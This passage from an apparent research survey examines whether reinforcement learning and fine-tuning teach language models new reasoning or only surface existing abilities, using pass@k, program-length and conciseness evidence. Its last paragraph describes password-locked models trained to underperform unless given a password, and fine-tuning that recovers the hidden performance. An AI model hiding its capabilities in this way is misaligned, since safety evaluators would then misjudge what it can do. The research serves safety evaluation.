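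Pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without adaptation, but a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought the same model to 78.4%, and even the largest programs barely improved on that. After later training, much shorter programs were enough for good performance. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 600 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score, but after its developers' full training, extending the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. That training had included GSM8K's own training questions, which could explain part of the effect.

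The same measure would suit concise reasoning. It would be the length of the shortest program that achieves a given accuracy within a given number of tokens. "Be concise" is ten characters, or 80 bits before compression, and it made Llama-3.2-3B briefer with no loss of accuracy, so that part of the ability was easy to surface. The instruction did not work on the two mathematics models, which needed worked examples, and those are far longer.

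Program length doesn't fully separate surfacing from teaching, though. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, so a short prompt counts as short even if it took a million trials to find. They also set no threshold for "superficial", and their estimates are upper limits, because a shorter program may always exist.

### The pass@k argument

Reinforcement learning changes models much more than light fine-tuning does, so it is a harder test of the view that training only surfaces abilities a model already has. Yue and colleagues used pass@k, the share of questions a model answers correctly at least once in k attempts. If training only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up with the trained one given enough attempts.

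They compared models before and after reinforcement learning for correctness, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but after tens or hundreds of attempts the originals overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original 32B model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while pass@256 steadily fell. An invented case with two questions shows how both can happen at once:

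| Model | Success rate, question A | Success rate, question B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Lucky guesses could inflate pass@k, so the researchers read traces by hand for GSM8K questions that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. The model had solved 25 of these questions at least once, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came with valid reasoning.

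The evidence that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the original is weaker. It rests on perplexity, a measure of how unfamiliar a text is to a model, for 16 responses from each model to two AIME problems. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the original. But perplexity averages over all tokens, so it can be low even when a few crucial tokens are so unlikely that the original model would almost never produce the whole response. Suppose the original model gives each of a response's 1,000 tokens a probability of 95%. The perplexity is 1.05. If five of those tokens are instead crucial choices that the model makes only 1% of the time, the perplexity rises only to 1.08, but the chance of making all five is 1 in 10 billion.

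Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but right after reinforcement learning. The original model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. This is clear evidence that training reweighted solutions the model could already produce, but the problems were easy, and one wrong greedy answer did not show that the model couldn't solve them.

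In a second small model, much of the early gain came from formatting. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when only correct answers in the required format counted. Du and colleagues reached 19.2% without training the original model, by adding the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened to its internal activations. These features mostly marked step breaks, operators and answer delimiters. After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues count this as a modest gain in reasoning, although single-attempt accuracy can't show whether the model could already have solved the additional problems given more attempts.

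The strategies that reinforcement learning can select depend on earlier training. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic problems to reason only forward, only backward, or with a random choice between the two, then trained them all with reinforcement learning on longer problems. The forward-only model levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only model at about 50%, while the mixed model did better because it learned which strategy suited which problem. By analogy, a model that has seen both terse and expansive solutions could choose between them. DeepSeekMath-7B may be such a model, since its training data came in three formats.

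### Why the range of solved problems narrows

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the loss at large k to questions that the original model rarely solves, so the loss doesn't have to mean that training can only reshuffle existing abilities. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which checks final answers.) If the model solves a question 2% of the time, a group of 16 training samples contains a correct answer only 28% of the time, so training seldom reinforces the solution but still changes the model in other ways. Keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such questions preserved the rare solutions.

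Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, argues that the loss is a necessary price. In this mathematical model, a language model chooses among a fixed set of strategies and uses strategy $j$ with probability $w_j$. If that strategy solves question $x$ with probability $q_{xj}$, the overall chance of success is

$$p_x = \sum_j w_j\, q_{xj}$$

Suppose one strategy always solves 70% of the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves only the remaining 30%. Using each strategy half the time gives 50% accuracy. Using the first 90% of the time raises accuracy to 66%, but the chance of solving each question in the 30% falls from 50% to 10%. Liu proves that whenever each strategy is the only way to solve some questions, every gain in average accuracy makes some question less likely to be solved.

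The proof is sound for that model, but its conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the set of strategies is fixed from the start, which already implies that reinforcement learning "cannot widen the reasoning frontier." The second is that the model uses the same mix of strategies for every question. Liu shows that the loss disappears when each question has its own independent mix. This matters for brevity because a language model that recognizes easy questions could be terse on those and thorough on the rest. A language model that can't recognize them would lose accuracy on hard questions as it moved toward the terse style, much as Concise-9B did on the longest competition problems.

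### Training that goes beyond the original samples

Some trained models solve more problems than their starting versions at every k tested. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports this for a 27B model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 96.3% of about 300 problems after reinforcement learning, compared with 85.7% for its starting version. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting version missed, and missed one that the starting version solved. The gap narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256. The starting version might solve some of the 33 with more attempts, because a problem with a success rate of 0.1% goes unsolved in 77% of runs of 256 attempts.

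Ordinary reinforcement learning can't learn from problems that a model always fails, because a group of answers with none correct produces no signal. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 samples per problem to find the limit of what a model could solve. A teacher model then supplied reasoning traces for 20 problems near that limit, and reinforcement learning followed. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the five original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

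A small training set isn't enough to show that fine-tuning only surfaced an existing ability. Sixty problems with traces is far fewer than the 1,000 examples in *LIMA*, but the traces came from another model and may have taught something new. A rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that they did, because doubling a success rate from 0.2% to 0.4% raises the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts from 40% to 64%, even if the model has gained no new ability.

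Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) report the result most directly relevant to concise reasoning in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by known rules, one step at a time, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. They then gave it problems that required reducing a string to a single symbol within 256 tokens. The ordinary step-by-step solution to the harder problems was too long to fit, so the model could solve them only by finding valid shortcuts.

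Reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final symbol in the right format produced shortcuts that combine rules into a single step. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model learned to turn "bae" straight into "a". The rules in its pretraining included none of these combined steps. They became more common than single steps after about 12,500 training iterations, and the model reused them across problems. At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model had solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

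The pretrained model failed on these problems because it didn't finish within 256 tokens. With more tokens, it might have solved some of them step by step, so reinforcement learning added the ability to solve them briefly. The pretrained model already had the underlying skills, but it apparently couldn't produce the short solutions, since none appeared in 1,024 samples.

Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers did less well. The model improved faster at first but then levelled off, and its steps included many invalid shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats failed answers. Fine-tuning trains the model to copy everything in a successful answer, including any bad step that happened not to spoil the result. Reinforcement learning also uses failed answers to the same problem, and discourages steps that are more common in them. The method of Munkhbat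 and colleagues also copies successful answers, so it is poorly suited to teaching new shortcuts, and its gains are more likely to come from shortcuts the model already had.

The researchers found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model needed at most 16 attempts to reach valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. The shortcuts carried over to new variables and to a pattern that training had never required. Training may have amplified an ability the starting model already had, but a few samples from that model would be unlikely to reveal it.

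### What would count as teaching

Short correct solutions from the fine-tuned model would be good evidence of teaching if the original model produces none in a large sample, either because it never solves the question or because all its correct answers are longer. To test this, researchers could set a token limit, choose questions outside the training data, and sample 1,024 answers per question from the original model, plus more under several conciseness prompts. If no answer is both correct and within the limit, the original model's rate of short correct answers is probably below 0.3%. If the fine-tuned model then succeeds 10% of the time, the rate has probably grown at least 34-fold. One round of best-of-16 selection can make a class of answers at most 16 times as common, so selection alone wouldn't explain the change.

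Repeated rounds of fine-tuning make it harder to tell whether an ability was surfaced or taught. Three rounds of best-of-16 could in principle take a solution from 1 in 10,000 answers to about 1 in 3. Each round would only make answers the current model already writes more common, but the result would look like a new ability to anyone who had taken a few hundred samples from the original model. A claim of elicitation should therefore state how many samples the search used.

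Most of the experiments on brevity don't allow this test. Concise-9B reached some answers sooner than its base model did, but the comparison forced the base model to answer early and didn't count the short traces it produced on its own. If a solution has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, eight ordinary samples per problem, as in that study's development set, would miss it 43% of the time. The 100 traces per AIME problem from Qwen3-8B come closer to being enough. At least three quarters of the problems had no trace under 2,000 words, so if a trained version solved many of them within that length, training may well have taught it something.

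Results also depend on the model family. *One Symptom, Three Levers* notes that even a random training signal can raise the mathematics scores of Qwen models, but not those of Llama or Olmo models. A random signal can't teach mathematics, so the gains must come from abilities learned in pretraining. Much of the evidence on concise reasoning also comes from Qwen models, and the Concise-9B recipe hardly shortened Olmo's answers, so successful elicitation in one family is weak evidence that it will work in others.

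### Default behaviour and capability

If a model can have an ability that doesn't appear under the ordinary prompt, a test under that prompt measures the model's habits as well as its capabilities. Average length, for example, doesn't show how much reasoning a model needs. The imaginary model that tries one approach after another writes about 8,800 tokens on average and needs all of them, while another model with the same average might have finished after 2,000. To tell the two apart, researchers have to shorten the reasoning, by prompting, cutting or training, and check whether accuracy drops.

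Default length is also partly the developer's choice. Qwen3 models can run with thinking switched on or off, and GPT-6 Astra can run with no reasoning tokens. The same parameters can therefore have several default lengths, so a claim that a model is wordier than necessary applies to only one setting.

A tight token budget can also hide ability, as it did for the untrained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500. Someone who saw only the score under that budget might conclude that later training taught the model mathematics, when it had only helped the model finish within the budget.

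Allowing many attempts can instead overstate a model's ability. A model that is right 0.5% of the time solves a question at least once in 72% of runs of 256 attempts, but this is of little use without a way to pick out the correct answer. On four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing finds the right answer at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Pass@k is therefore evidence of ability only where guessing is unlikely to succeed or someone has checked the reasoning.

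In safety testing, a developer might wrongly take a poor default score as proof that a dangerous ability is absent. To test whether fine-tuning guards against this mistake, Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They then recovered most of the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations. One demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, but multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred.
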